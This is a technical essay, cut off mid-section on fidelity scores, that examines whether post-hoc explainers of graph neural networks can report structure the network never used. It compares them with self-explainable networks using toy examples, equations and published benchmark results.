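# Post-hoc and self-explainable graph neural networks: can a separate explainer report structure the model never used?

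## What are the two kinds of explanation, and what is the charge against post-hoc explainers?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as input: a set of nodes, the edges that join them, and usually a list of numbers (the features) for each node. A molecule, for example, can be represented as a graph with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and chemists use GNNs to predict whether a compound is toxic or likely to work as a drug. Like other neural networks, GNNs don't give reasons for their predictions, and since about 2019 researchers have tried to supply those reasons in two ways. A post-hoc explainer takes a trained network, leaves it unchanged, and picks out the part of the graph behind a given prediction. In a self-explainable GNN, one component of the network selects or weights part of the graph, and another predicts from the result. Both methods produce an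 explanatory subgraph, meaning the nodes and edges presented as the reason for the prediction.

Researchers who build self-explainable networks often justify the effort by arguing that a post-hoc explainer, as a separate program, cannot use what the network learned internally, and so may report structure that has only a spurious connection with the answer. Survey articles repeat this argument. It is vague, because "spurious" can mean two quite different things, as a small example shows.

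### Message passing on a house and a cycle

Researchers often test explainers on artificial graphs in which they have planted the right answer. In the BA-2Motifs dataset, which Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) describe in *A Survey of Trustworthy Graph Learning*, every graph is a random base with one small pattern, or motif, attached. The motif is either a ring of five nodes or a "house", which is the same ring with one extra edge that divides it into a square and a triangular roof. The task is graph classification, so the network must give each whole graph one label, according to its motif.

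A GNN computes a vector for each node and then repeatedly combines it with the vectors of the node's neighbours, a procedure known as message passing. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, break one round of it into three steps:

$$m_{ij} = \mathrm{MSG}(h_i, h_j, r_{ij}), \qquad M_i = \mathrm{AGG}(\{m_{ij} : j \in N(i)\}), \qquad h_i' = \mathrm{UPDATE}(M_i, h_i)$$

Here $h_i$ is the current vector of node $i$, $r_{ij}$ is the type of the edge between $i$ and $j$, and $N(i)$ is the set of $i$'s neighbours. Node $i$ pools one message from each neighbour and combines the result with its current vector to get its new one.

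In a simple example that uses the house without its base graph, every node starts with the number 1. Each node receives its neighbours' numbers as messages and replaces its own number with their sum. After one round, each node holds its count of neighbours, which is 2 at the tip of the roof, 3 at each end of the beam and 2 at each bottom corner. In the ring, every node holds 2. A second round gives 6 at the tip of the roof, 7 at each end of the beam and 5 at each bottom corner, against 4 everywhere in the ring. To classify the whole graph, the network must merge the node values into one, for example by adding them up. After a single round, the totals are 12 for the house and 10 for the ring, so a cut-off at 11 separates the two.

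Real GNNs have learned weights in all of these functions and use long vectors instead of single numbers, but information travels in the same way. After a few rounds, each node's vector mixes contributions from everything within a few steps of it, so nobody can tell which edges mattered just by looking at the final vectors. The toy network also has no representation of a house, although the label depends on whether the graph contains one. Each edge adds 2 to the total, so the network counts edges, which is enough to classify every isolated house and ring correctly.

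### GNNExplainer: a mask over a frozen network

Ying and colleagues presented GNNExplainer as the first general method for explaining the predictions of any GNN, and it remains the usual reference point for post-hoc explanation. The method looks for a small subgraph $G_S$ that tells us as much as possible about the network's prediction $Y$. The measure is mutual information, the amount in bits that knowing one variable tells about another. Leaving node features aside, the goal is

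$$\max_{G_S} \; I(Y; G_S) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The network is frozen, so $H(Y)$ is a constant, and the whole task comes down to finding the subgraph on which the network is least uncertain.

Trying every subgraph is out of the question. Six edges allow only 64 combinations, but thirty allow more than a billion. GNNExplainer therefore replaces the yes-or-no choice for each edge with a weight between 0 and 1. If $A$ is the adjacency matrix (the table of which nodes are joined), the method learns a matrix $M$ of the same size, squeezes its entries into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function $\sigma$, and multiplies the two entry by entry. The result, $A \odot \sigma(M)$, is a masked graph in which some edges carry their messages at nearly full strength and others hardly at all. Low entropy alone would also favour a mask that made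 the network confident of the wrong class. The version that Ying and colleagues actually optimise names the class $y$:

$$\min_M \; -\log P_f\big(Y = y \mid A \odot \sigma(M)\big)$$

with $f$ for the trained network. Gradient descent then adjusts the mask and never touches $f$. Two extra terms shape the outcome: a penalty on the sum of the mask, which keeps the explanation small, and an entropy term that pushes each weight towards 0 or 1. At the end the method discards the edges with low weights and presents the rest. A similar mask over the node features shows which of those the prediction depended on.

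What the mask explains depends on the choice of $y$. If $y$ is the network's own predicted class, the mask is meant to explain why the network made that prediction. Ying and colleagues also allow $y$ to be the true label, in which case the mask is meant to show how to make the network predict that label. On a graph that the network misclassifies, the two masks can differ completely.

We can follow the optimisation by hand for the edge-counting network. Suppose the network turns its total $s$ into a probability of "house" of $\sigma(s - 11)$, which is 0.73 for the intact house. Under a mask, the total is twice the sum of the edge weights. If the penalty is 0.5 per unit of weight, the best mask keeps all six edges at full strength, or as near to it as the sigmoid allows. If the penalty is 1, the best sum of weights falls to 5.5, and the probability of "house" falls to one half. The loss is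 the same however the 5.5 is spread, whether the beam loses half its weight or all six edges lose a little. This is the right result for a network that treats all edges alike, but it means that a mask that happened to single out the beam would be no better an explanation than any other mask with the same total weight. The size of the explanation also depends on the penalty, which the user chose.

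Ying and colleagues capped the size of the explanation in their experiments. The cap was 10 on real data, and on the artificial graphs they set it to the size of the planted motif, which gives the method a hint nobody would have in practice. The optimisation also starts afresh for each graph, whereas later methods such as PGExplainer train one network to produce masks for many graphs.

### Networks that select before they predict

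A self-explainable GNN has the form

$$f(G) = g(e(G))$$

The extractor $e$ takes the whole graph $G$ and returns a subgraph, and the classifier $g$ predicts the label from that subgraph. (Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues (2023) swap the two letters in *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, so their $g$ is the extractor.) Training adjusts both parts together to bring $g(e(G))$ close to the true label, under some constraint that stops $e$ from passing the whole graph through. A prototype-based variant compares the input with typical examples it has learned and predicts the label from the similarity.

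On the house attached to its base, a well-trained extractor would return the six edges of the house, and the classifier would receive only those edges. This design is attractive because the explanation is the classifier's input, whereas GNNExplainer has to work out afterwards which edges the network relied on. When $e$ removes an edge outright, that edge can affect the answer only through $e$'s choice of what to keep.

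GNNExplainer is usually trained to find the edges that preserve a given network's prediction, whether or not it is correct, while the extractor in a self-explainable network is trained to find edges that help a classifier predict the true label. A self-explainable network can therefore explain its own predictions, but not those of a different network that a hospital or bank may already use.

### How the literature words the charges

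Critics usually make two complaints about post-hoc explainers together, but the two are separate. One is that the explainers can pick out spurious features. Kakkad and colleagues write that post-hoc methods may not always be accurate, because they can end up "extracting features that are spuriously correlated with the task". They cite four references in support, including the papers that introduced ProtGNN and GSAT, which are both self-explainable networks. The survey is therefore partly repeating criticism from researchers who built the rival design. The claim may still be correct, but its source is a reason to check the experiments. The wording also leaves open whether the explainer or the trained network is responsible for the spurious feature, since a feature can correlate with the task whether or not the network uses it.

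The other complaint is that post-hoc explainers have limited access to the model. Zheng, He and Li (2026), in *Towards Global Counterfactual-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, write that the post-hoc approach "limits the explainer's access to the model's internal decision-making process". They also make the narrower claim that an explainer that comes after the GNN cannot make use of how the GNN learned its representations, and that its explanations may be unstable or inconsistent as a result. An explainer applied after training has by definition missed the training, but whether it also lacks access to the finished network depends on the method.

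Xia, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Learning*, state the access charge in its broadest form, defining post-hoc methods as ones that work without the model's internal parameters. But the post-hoc explainers listed in their chapter include methods that follow the network's gradients or pass its scores back layer by layer, both of which require access to the model's internals. Kakkad and colleagues call such methods "white-box" and treat them as a regular part of the post-hoc family. The broad charge therefore cannot be true of all post-hoc methods, though it may be true of some.

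Papers on applications make variants of these charges. *SEASONED* (2025), on detecting malicious blockchain contracts, objects that post-hoc explainers are not trained jointly with the detection model and may be biased or inaccurate. *SoREX* (2025), on recommendation in social networks, attributes the problem to a distribution shift between explanations and predictions, meaning that the network receives inputs unlike those it was trained on. Both papers, like Zheng and colleagues, present self-explainable networks as the remedy, but the three differ on exactly what goes wrong.

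### Two meanings of "spurious"

Suppose that, in the example of houses and rings, nearly all the houses in the training data are attached to a tree-shaped base and nearly all the rings to a ladder-shaped one. The label still depends only on the motif. The tree is now what machine-learning researchers call a shortcut, which is structure that correlates with the label in the training data but does not cause it. A network may learn to recognise trees and ignore the motif, since that gives almost perfect training accuracy, or it may equally well learn to recognise houses.

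Suppose the trained network receives a graph of a house attached to a tree and predicts "house", and the explainer highlights the tree's edges. Those edges are "spuriously correlated with the task" regardless of how the network made its prediction, but whether the explainer is right depends entirely on whether the network used them.

If the network relied on the tree, the network is flawed but the explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches what the network used. The explanation is also valuable, because the developer can learn from it that the network will probably fail on a house attached to a ladder. Ying and colleagues give finding a network's systematic mistakes before deployment as one reason for explaining GNNs. If the network relied on the house instead, the tree is unused structure, which plays no part in the network's prediction on the full graph. The explanation is then unfaithful,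 and a developer who believed it would try to fix a fault that the network does not have.

The shortcut version of the charge applies to self-explainable networks as well as post-hoc explainers. If the training data are flawed in the same way, a self-explainable network's extractor can learn to select the tree and its classifier can learn to read it. Wu and colleagues describe DIR, a self-explainable method designed for this problem. It tries to separate the causal part of the graph from the rest, because explanations may rest on shortcuts when the data are biased. *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* (2022) reports that GSAT removed spurious correlations better than every other method in a comparison with invariant learning (training that aims at patterns that hold across different conditions). This result is evidence about which network is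 less likely to learn a shortcut, not about whether a separate explainer misreports the network it is given.

### Faithful and plausible

Much of the confusion comes from judging explanations by how sensible they look. An explanation is plausible when it matches what people expect, or the known cause of the label. Ying and colleagues trained a network on MUTAG, a set of 4,337 molecules labeled by whether they cause mutations in a species of *Salmonella*, and found that GNNExplainer picked out a carbon ring and the chemical groups NH₂ and NO₂. They call this correct because chemists know these structures to be mutagenic. The explanation does agree with chemistry, but to conclude that the network used those groups, we must also assume that an accurate network must have found the same cause as the chemists.

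Their scores on artificial graphs rest on a similar assumption. Ying and colleagues counted an explainer as accurate when it gave high weights to the edges of the planted motif, and on that measure GNNExplainer beat the alternatives by 17.1% on average and by up to 43.0% on the hardest dataset. If only the motif predicts the label and the network is accurate, we can reasonably suppose that the network responds to the motif in some way. But it may not respond to the shape the researchers had in mind, as the edge-counting network shows.

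*Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology*, an article on drug discovery, makes the opposite complaint, that GNNExplainer's objective doesn't account for biological plausibility, so the method can choose edges that are statistically important but make no sense as a mechanism. This is a limitation for a biologist who wants to learn about the disease, but it can be useful to someone who wants to learn about the neural network. If the neural network relies on an edge that makes no biological sense, the explanation should show that edge, and an objective that favoured plausible edges would help to hide it.

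Zheng and colleagues turned images of handwritten digits into graphs, with pixels as nodes, and adapted GNNExplainer to produce counterfactuals, which are changes to the input that alter the prediction. The goal was to make the classifier label a "0" as a "1". The adapted GNNExplainer succeeded on 98.49% of the zeros, slightly more than the 97.80% for their own self-explainable network, but its edits were more than twice as large, and the example they show consists of scattered pixels that resemble neither digit. They suggest that the method may be exploiting the classifier's sensitivity to small, meaningless changes, which seems likely. Because the edits do change the prediction, they correctly show that the classifier is sensitive to scattered pixels. They don't show what the classifier used to classify the original zero, so this result cannot count as a case of an explainer reporting structure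 the model never used.

The table takes the house on a tree, which the network has labelled "house", and asks about one piece of structure only, the tree.

| | The explainer reports the tree | The explainer leaves the tree out |
|---|---|---|
| **The network used the tree** | The network recognises trees, and the mask highlights the tree. A faithful explanation of a flawed network. | The network recognises trees, but the mask highlights only the house. The explanation omits the real basis of the prediction. |
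| **The network did not use the tree** | The network recognises houses, but the mask highlights the tree. An unfaithful explanation: it reports unused structure. | The network recognises houses, and the mask highlights only the house. Leaving the tree out is correct. |

Only the lower left cell supports the claim that a separate explainer reports structure the model never used. A good explainer's results should fall in the upper left cell when the network is bad. Critics who count every shortcut in an explanation against the explainer confuse the two cells.

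The upper right cell is easy to misread. If the network relies on the tree and the mask highlights the house, the explainer has both omitted structure the network used and reported structure it ignored. Yet the explanation will look perfect to anyone who knows the rule behind the labels, and a benchmark that scores explanations against the planted motif will give it the top score and give a lower score to a mask that faithfully shows the tree. Telling these cases apart requires some independent knowledge of what the network used, which agreement with the known cause of the label does not provide. The usual substitute is a fidelity score, which measures how much the prediction changes when one removes the explanatory subgraph or keeps it alone.

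## Can a post-hoc explainer use what the network has learned inside?

It is easy to check whether a post-hoc explainer can use what the network has learned inside, because a method's description has to include what it takes from the trained network. Some explainers take only the network's predictions, while others need its gradients, its weights or the vectors it computes for each node.

| What the explainer takes from the network | Methods | What it does with it |
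|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | PGM-Explainer, SubgraphX | Alters the graph and records how the prediction responds |
| Gradients | GNNExplainer, Integrated Gradients | Follows how the output changes with small changes to edges or features |
| Weights and node values, layer by layer | GNN-LRP | Divides the output score among paths through the graph |
| Hidden node vectors | PGExplainer, GraphMask, LogiX | Computes the importance of edges or nodes from their vectors |
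| Explanations from another explainer | GLGExplainer | Groups them and combines the groups into a logical formula |

PGM-Explainer and SubgraphX use only the network's outputs, not what it has learned inside. According to *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2022), PGM-Explainer alters the graph many times, records the network's output each time, and fits a Bayesian network (a model of which variables depend on which) to the results. SubgraphX prunes nodes in a tree search and scores the remaining subgraphs with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players. Neither method could distinguish between two networks that always gave the same outputs but computed them differently.

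GNN-LRP, by contrast, uses only the network's internals. In *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, Schnake and colleagues (2020) pass the output score back one layer at a time to score walks, which are sequences of connected nodes with one step for each layer. The edge-counting network from the last section gives the house a score of 12. The house has 12 one-step walks, because each of its six edges runs in both directions, so every walk gets a score of 1. Equal scores are right for a network that treats all edges alike. In real networks, each walk's share of the output score depends on the learned weights. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) sets out one version of the rule for passing scores back, which replaces each weight matrix $W$ with $W + \gamma \max(0, W)$. A larger $\gamma$ gives more influence to positive weights.

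A drawback of this kind of access is that a method that depends on the weights may give different explanations for two networks that compute the same function with different weights. *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov, 2020) criticizes gradient and decomposition methods for this. So giving an explainer as much access as possible isn't obviously better.

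### PGExplainer: edge weights from node vectors

PGExplainer takes the frozen network's hidden vectors as input, while GNNExplainer uses the network's gradients but not these vectors. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020) designed PGExplainer in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* to learn from many graphs and then explain new ones without retraining. Such an explainer needs a description of each edge, which PGExplainer builds from the hidden vectors the network has already computed.

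To explain the label of a whole graph, PGExplainer first runs the trained network on the full graph and collects the final vector $z_i$ of every node. For each edge, it joins the vectors of the two end nodes and feeds the result to a small neural network with parameters $\Psi$, which returns a single number:

$$\omega_{ij} = \mathrm{MLP}_\Psi([z_i; z_j])$$

If the task is to label one node, the input also includes that node's vector, because an edge may matter to one node's label but not to another's. The probability of keeping the edge is $\sigma(\omega_{ij})$, which is 0.88 when $\omega_{ij}$ is 2.

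During training, PGExplainer samples masks from these probabilities. Gradient descent cannot pass through a hard yes-or-no choice, so the method draws a random number $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1 for each edge and computes a soft weight:

$$\hat{e}_{ij} = \sigma\big((\log \epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon) + \omega_{ij})/\tau\big)$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how close the weights come to 0 or 1. With $\omega_{ij} = 2$ and a low random draw of $\epsilon = 0.05$, the edge gets a weight of 0.28 at a temperature of 1 and almost 0 at a temperature of 0.1. The frozen network then makes a prediction from the masked graph, and training adjusts $\Psi$ to reduce the gap between this prediction and the original one. The loss also penalizes the size of the mask, according to *Explainability in subgraphs-enhanced Graph Neural Networks* (2022). After training, PGExplainer can score all the edges of a new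 graph in one pass.

PGExplainer is therefore a plain counterexample to the general charge, and one that Xia and colleagues themselves list as a post-hoc method.

But an explainer can read the vectors and still be unfaithful. After one round of the edge-counting network, PGExplainer would receive the pair (3, 3) for the beam of the house and for no other edge, so it could easily learn to single out the beam, even though the network counts every edge equally. PGExplainer checks its mask against what the network used only by comparing predictions, and here, as with GNNExplainer, any mask with the right total weight passes. PGExplainer's small network can also learn its own patterns from the graphs it trains on.

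### GraphMask: a gate on every message

PGExplainer produces one mask for the whole network, so it can't show at which layer an edge mattered. GraphMask, the method that Schlichtkrull and colleagues propose, puts a gate on every message in every layer. For the message $m_{u,v}^{(k)}$ from node $u$ to node $v$ at layer $k$, the gate is

$$z_{u,v}^{(k)} = g_\pi\big(h_u^{(k-1)}, h_v^{(k-1)}, m_{u,v}^{(k)}\big)$$

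where $g_\pi$ is a single-layer neural network and the two $h$ terms are the nodes' vectors from the layer before. The gate depends only on information that the original network had at that point, and not on later layers or the final answer. GraphMask then replaces the message with

$$\tilde{m}_{u,v}^{(k)} = z_{u,v}^{(k)} \, m_{u,v}^{(k)} + \big(1 - z_{u,v}^{(k)}\big) \, b^{(k)}$$

An open gate lets the message through, and a closed gate replaces it with a learned baseline vector $b^{(k)}$. The baseline is used because a network trained on nodes with many neighbours may become unstable if most of their messages are removed, even when the content of those messages was irrelevant. Training minimises the number of open gates across a whole dataset while keeping the predictions within a set tolerance of the originals. The network's own parameters stay fixed.

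Schlichtkrull and colleagues tested GraphMask on a task where they knew which edges the network needed. Each graph was a star with 6 to 12 coloured edges, and the network had to predict whether one given colour was more common than another. The network classified every example correctly, which requires counting both colours, so when the answer was yes, a faithful explanation should keep every edge of those two colours and drop the rest.

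GraphMask scored 99.4 on F1, which combines precision (the share of reported edges that belong in the explanation) with recall (the share of edges belonging in the explanation that are reported). GNNExplainer scored 28.7. Its precision was 100%, but its recall was 16.8%, because a single edge of the more common colour is enough to make the network repeat its answer. GNNExplainer left out structure the network had used. Critics usually describe the opposite failure, in which an explainer reports structure the network ignored, and GNNExplainer did not do that here.

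Schlichtkrull and colleagues call this fault hindsight bias and attribute GraphMask's success to training on many examples. A version that set the gates separately for each graph scored only 41.2. That version also didn't use the hidden vectors, so the comparison doesn't show how much those vectors contributed. Integrated Gradients, which uses gradients alone, scored 90.8.

On a real question-answering network with three graph layers, GraphMask kept 27% of the edges, mostly in the bottom layer, and accuracy changed by 0.4%. GNNExplainer assigned 4.3% of its importance to the bottom layer. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues removed one layer at a time, accuracy fell by 26% without the bottom layer and by 7% without the top one. This supports GraphMask's emphasis on the bottom layer, although the network was not trained to work with a layer missing.

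They also found that a network's internal quantities can be misleading about which edges are unimportant. A network for identifying the roles of words in a sentence already had a gate on every message. Removing the 42% of messages with the lowest gate values cut the F1 score by 16.1%. GraphMask removed at least 84% of the messages from the two versions of the system, and the score fell by less than 1%.

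### Logical rules from hidden vectors

*Faithful Explanations for Graph Classification using Logic* (Ragno, Plantevit and Robardet, 2025) goes further and builds a readable copy of part of the network. A graph classifier typically pools its node vectors into one vector for the whole graph, and a final classifier turns that vector into a label. The paper's method, LogiX, trains a special layer to imitate the final classifier. This layer uses thresholds to turn the entries of the graph vector into yes-or-no conditions. Its weights cannot be negative, so its rule can be read off by finding the minimal sets of conditions whose weights add up to more than a cut-off. Ragno's *On Logic-Based Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* gives an example with weights of 5, 2 and 2 and a cut-off of 2.5. The condition with weight 5 is enough alone and the other two are enough together, so the rule is $x_1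 \lor (x_2 \land x_3)$.

LogiX then traces the rule back to the nodes. If the network pools by adding, each node gets credit for its own value. If it pools by taking the maximum, the node with the largest value gets all the credit. In another of Ragno's examples, the rule requires both a sum and a maximum. Three nodes contribute equally to the sum, but only one supplies the maximum, so that node gets about 70% of the credit and the other two get 15% each.

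The logic layer agreed with the original network on every graph in BA-2Motifs, but on only 87.8% of the molecules in the NCI1 dataset, so for roughly one molecule in eight the rule explains an answer that the network didn't give. Ragno and colleagues accept that a rule about entries in a hidden vector may mean nothing to a human reader, so they show example subgraphs whose nodes satisfy each rule. LogiX also leaves the message-passing layers unexplained. Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) address this gap in *LogicXGNN* with conditions designed to capture the message passing itself. Their first version, *Extracting Interpretable Logic Rules from Graph Neural Networks* (2025), uses decision trees to translate hidden conditions into properties of the input graph.

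GLGExplainer (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2022, *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts*) also produces logical formulas, but it builds them from another post-hoc method's explanations of individual graphs rather than directly from the network. It clusters similar explanations into concepts and combines the concepts into a formula. If the original explainer reported structure the network didn't use, the formula may repeat the mistake.

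Ragno and colleagues complain that most post-hoc methods analyse a model's internal representations instead of its reasoning. This is nearly the opposite of the objection that post-hoc explainers can't use what the network has learned inside. Their experiments give little reason to equate access with faithfulness. PGExplainer scored poorly on fidelity although it uses the node vectors. SubgraphX, which uses only predictions, matched LogiX with a perfect score on BA-2Motifs in the test that removed the least important nodes.

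### Reading the representation without changing it

A narrower criticism still applies to all these explainers. They leave the network's parameters fixed, so nothing they find can improve its vectors or predictions. In a self-explainable network, the training signal from the explanation reaches the predictor, and in GSAT the extractor and classifier share the encoder that computes the node vectors. Ragno and his coauthors have since moved in this direction. *On Logic-based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks* presents their LogiX-GIN, which builds logic layers into the network instead of fitting them to a finished one.

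A post-hoc explainer does not need to take part in training to describe the finished network. The architecture and final weights determine every prediction, so two networks that share both use the same parts of a graph, however they were trained. Training history may explain why a network came to rely on a shortcut, but we don't need it to find out that the network relies on one.

Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of joint training on their own self-explainable network. In one variant, they trained the predictor first and the counterfactual components afterwards. This variant lost more coverage than any other, where coverage is the share of graphs with an undesired label for which the method finds a change that flips the prediction. Freezing only a pretrained encoder also reduced coverage substantially. Joint training clearly made counterfactuals easier to find, but it did so by changing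 the network, because the encoder could learn vectors on which the edits would work. An explainer that finds fewer counterfactuals for a fixed network has therefore not necessarily misreported anything about it.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) make the complaint about the lost training signal most fully in *SES*. They describe post-hoc explanations as "disjointed" from the network's predictions and fault earlier self-explainable networks for not using explanations to improve accuracy. Their network, SES, labels the nodes of a single large graph and trains in two phases. In the first phase, a mask generator takes vectors from the network's first layer and produces masks that weight each node's features and neighbours. The generator and the network train together to label nodes correctly, both with and without the masks, and a further loss term trains the generator to distinguish real neighbours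 from randomly chosen non-neighbours.

In the second phase, SES uses the explanation as training data. For each node, it selects the neighbours with the highest weights and an equal number of non-neighbours. A triplet loss then trains the network to place the node's vector closer to those of the selected neighbours than to those of the non-neighbours. Huang and colleagues tested SES on two citation networks (Cora and CiteSeer), a network of political blogs (PolBlogs) and a co-authorship network of computer scientists (CS). The table gives accuracy in percent, with a standard graph convolutional network (GCN) as the starting point.

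| | Cora | CiteSeer | PolBlogs | CS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GCN | 86.83 | 75.50 | 93.86 | 90.08 |
| SES without the triplet loss | 88.31 | 76.80 | 95.42 | 93.26 |
| Second phase with GNNExplainer's masks | 75.51 | 74.73 | 92.16 | 92.72 |
| Second phase with PGExplainer's masks | 87.48 | 75.64 | 95.05 | 93.08 |
| Full SES | 90.64 | 78.51 | 97.90 | 94.54 |

SES beat the plain GCN by 3 to 4.5 points. Being self-explainable was not enough to produce this gain, since two earlier self-explainable networks, SEGNN and ProtGNN, scored below the plain GCN on Cora. PGExplainer's masks gave results equal to or better than the GCN's on all four datasets. A post-hoc explanation can evidently provide a training signal if training resumes, but it then describes the network as it was before the further training.

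The lower accuracy with post-hoc masks does not show that SES's explanations are more reliable, though Huang and colleagues take it as a sign that they are. If a network has learned the tree shortcut, a mask that highlights the house is unfaithful but would be excellent for training, while training on a faithful mask would reinforce the error. An explanation that helps prediction is related to the label, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. In a citation network, where linked papers often share a topic, pulling neighbours' vectors together may raise accuracy whether or not the network had relied on those neighbours. An ablation with randomly chosen neighbours would have tested this, but none was included.

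Huang and colleagues say that the second phase refines accuracy without affecting explainability, so the masks are finished before the network's parameters stop changing. But the final network still receives the masked graph, so the masks have some influence on its predictions.

Their more direct evidence is a fidelity test that removes each node's five most important features and measures the drop in accuracy. With a GCN, the drop was 14.7% for SES and 8.3% for GNNExplainer on Cora, and 16.1% and 4.3% on CiteSeer. Huang and colleagues credit joint training, because the drops for SES shrank to 5.27% and 1.79% when they removed the training loss on masked predictions. But by their own equations, only that loss trains the feature part of the mask generator. The ablation therefore compares a trained feature mask with an essentially untrained one, which provides little evidence about whether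 joint training works better than separate training. On PolBlogs, the essentially untrained mask still produced a drop of 48.53%, well above GNNExplainer's 40.5%, so a large drop on that dataset is hardly evidence of a good explanation.

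## What happens when a trained network is shown only part of a graph?

GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and most other post-hoc explainers run the frozen network on masked graphs, which are unlike the graphs it trained on. For example, a network that predicts toxicity trains on whole molecules, but a mask may leave it with only three atoms and two bonds. Because of this distribution shift, the network's response to the fragment may depend on things that played no part in its prediction for the molecule. The GSAT paper raises the same concern about post-hoc explainers. A shift may also account for part of the large drop Huang and colleagues measured on PolBlogs with an essentially untrained mask, because removing almost any features leaves the network with an unfamiliar input.

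### A triangle and a two-edge path

Suppose a network has to decide whether a graph contains a triangle. It gives the graph a score of +1 if there is one and −1 if there isn't, and a sigmoid turns the score into a probability of "triangle". The network also adds 3 to the score whenever the mean degree (the average number of neighbours per node) is below 1.5. No training graph was that sparse, so training never corrected this error.

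The graph we want to explain has 20 nodes, 24 edges and one triangle. Each edge connects two nodes, so the mean degree is 2 × 24 / 20 = 2.4. The table shows how the network responds to this graph and to parts of it, after we drop any node left without edges. The path is two connected edges outside the triangle.

| Graph the network receives | Mean degree | Score | Probability of "triangle" |
|---|---|---|---|
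| Full graph | 2.4 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Triangle alone | 2.0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Path alone | 1.33 | −1 + 3 = 2 | 0.88 |
| Full graph without the path | at least 2.2 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Full graph without the triangle | at least 2.1 | −1 | 0.27 |

An explainer that searches for the subgraph with the highest probability, as GNNExplainer does, will choose the path over the triangle. A size penalty favors the path further because it has fewer edges. But deleting the path from the full graph doesn't change the network's output, so the explainer has reported structure the network didn't use. It measured the network's response to the path correctly, but that response isn't evidence about the full graph, where the quirk was inactive.

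The result depends on the explainer's design. An explainer that tries to match the original probability, rather than maximise it, would choose the triangle, because the triangle and the full graph both give 0.73. But if the quirk added 2 instead of 3, the path would also give 0.73, and the size penalty would favour it. If the explainer keeps all 20 nodes, both fragments have a mean degree below 1.5, and the triangle scores higher than the path, 0.98 to 0.88. However, the network would also give 0.88 to 20 nodes with no edges, so a strong size penalty could produce an empty explanation.

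### Two sources of spurious explanations

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, analyse this problem with a causal diagram. They call an explanation spurious when it lies outside the genuine rationale of the prediction, so they mean unused structure and not a shortcut in the data. Their diagram has two paths between the graph $G$ and the predicted label $\hat{Y}$:

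$$G \to C \to \hat{Y} \qquad\qquad G \leftarrow S \to \hat{Y}$$

$C$ stands for the patterns that the network extracts from the graph and bases its prediction on. $S$ stands for background factors that affect both the graph and the network's response, such as the overall distribution of graphs. Jiang, Liu and Xiong (2023), in *When Graph Neural Network Meets Causality*, describe the general form of the second path, in which a common cause, or confounder, can make two variables correlate without either affecting the other. Because a frozen network's output depends only on its input, the arrow from $S$ to $\hat{Y}$ makes most sense as shorthand for the effect of the training distribution on the network's weights. As a result of that training, the network responds reliably to familiar graphs and unpredictably to others.

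The diagram shows two ways a masked graph can keep the original label for the wrong reason. The masked graph may be so unlike the training data that its hidden vector is far from any the classifier has learned to handle, as with the two-edge path. Or the network may extract a different pattern $C$ from the masked graph than from the full one, even if the masked graph resembles the training data.

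One example is a film review from the Graph-SST5 dataset, which turns sentences into graphs with words as nodes and grammatical links as edges. According to the review, the film won't win any Academy Awards but "will definitely win some hearts". The network labels the review positive. GNNExplainer gave "definitely win some hearts" as the explanation in one run and "win academy awards" in another, a phrase that is positive only because the mask removed the negation.

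The two runs show that preserving the label isn't enough to single out one explanation, but they don't show which of the two is unfaithful. We would naturally suspect the awards phrase, although a network that ignores negation could have counted it as praise in the full sentence too. Zhao and colleagues add that poorly trained networks make both problems worse, since their predictions are already unstable.

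### Do trained networks respond badly to masked graphs?

The triangle network was built to fail, so its failure is not evidence of how often the problem occurs. In *MixupExplainer*, Zhang, Luo and Wei (2023) measured the shift in trained networks by comparing the hidden vector of each full graph with the vector of its planted motif alone. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The size of the shift evidently depends on the dataset, since the average similarity was 0.58 on BA-2Motifs and 0.78 on MUTAG, but 0.96 on Tree-Circles, a dataset of six-node rings attached to a tree.

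Masks also give edges fractional weights, whereas most networks train on graphs whose edges are either present or absent. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, varied these weights for a graph convolutional network (GCN) trained on BA-2Motifs. Accuracy stayed high only when the motif edges and the base edges both had weights near 1. With motif edges weighted 0.9 and base edges 0.3, the network misclassified a graph it had previously labelled correctly. We would hope for roughly these weights from a good explainer, but the loss function would penalise it for assigning them.

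*NICE* (Luo, Yin and colleagues, 2026) masked graphs according to the annotated correct explanation instead of searching for one. On Rings-Count, a molecular benchmark, support for the original prediction fell by 0.57 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.59 for a random mask of the same size. An explainer guided by these predictions would get almost no indication that it had found the annotated edges. The gap was wider on the related Rings-Max benchmark, where support fell by 0.36 with the annotated mask and 0.48 with the random one.

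These experiments show that the quantity explainers optimise can be misleading. They don't show an explainer choosing structure the network didn't use, and the network may not have used the annotated edges.

### Fidelity scores have the same weakness

The usual test of faithfulness also runs the network on masked graphs. Let $S_i$ be the explanatory subgraph for graph $G_i$, and let $f(\cdot)_{y_i}$ be the probability that the network gives to label $y_i$. Over $N$ graphs, the two standard scores are

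$$\mathrm{Fidelity}^+ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(G_i)_{y_i} - f(G_i \setminus S_i)_{y_i}\big), \qquad \mathrm{Fidelity}^- = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(G_i)_{y_i} - f(S_i)_{y_i}\big)$$

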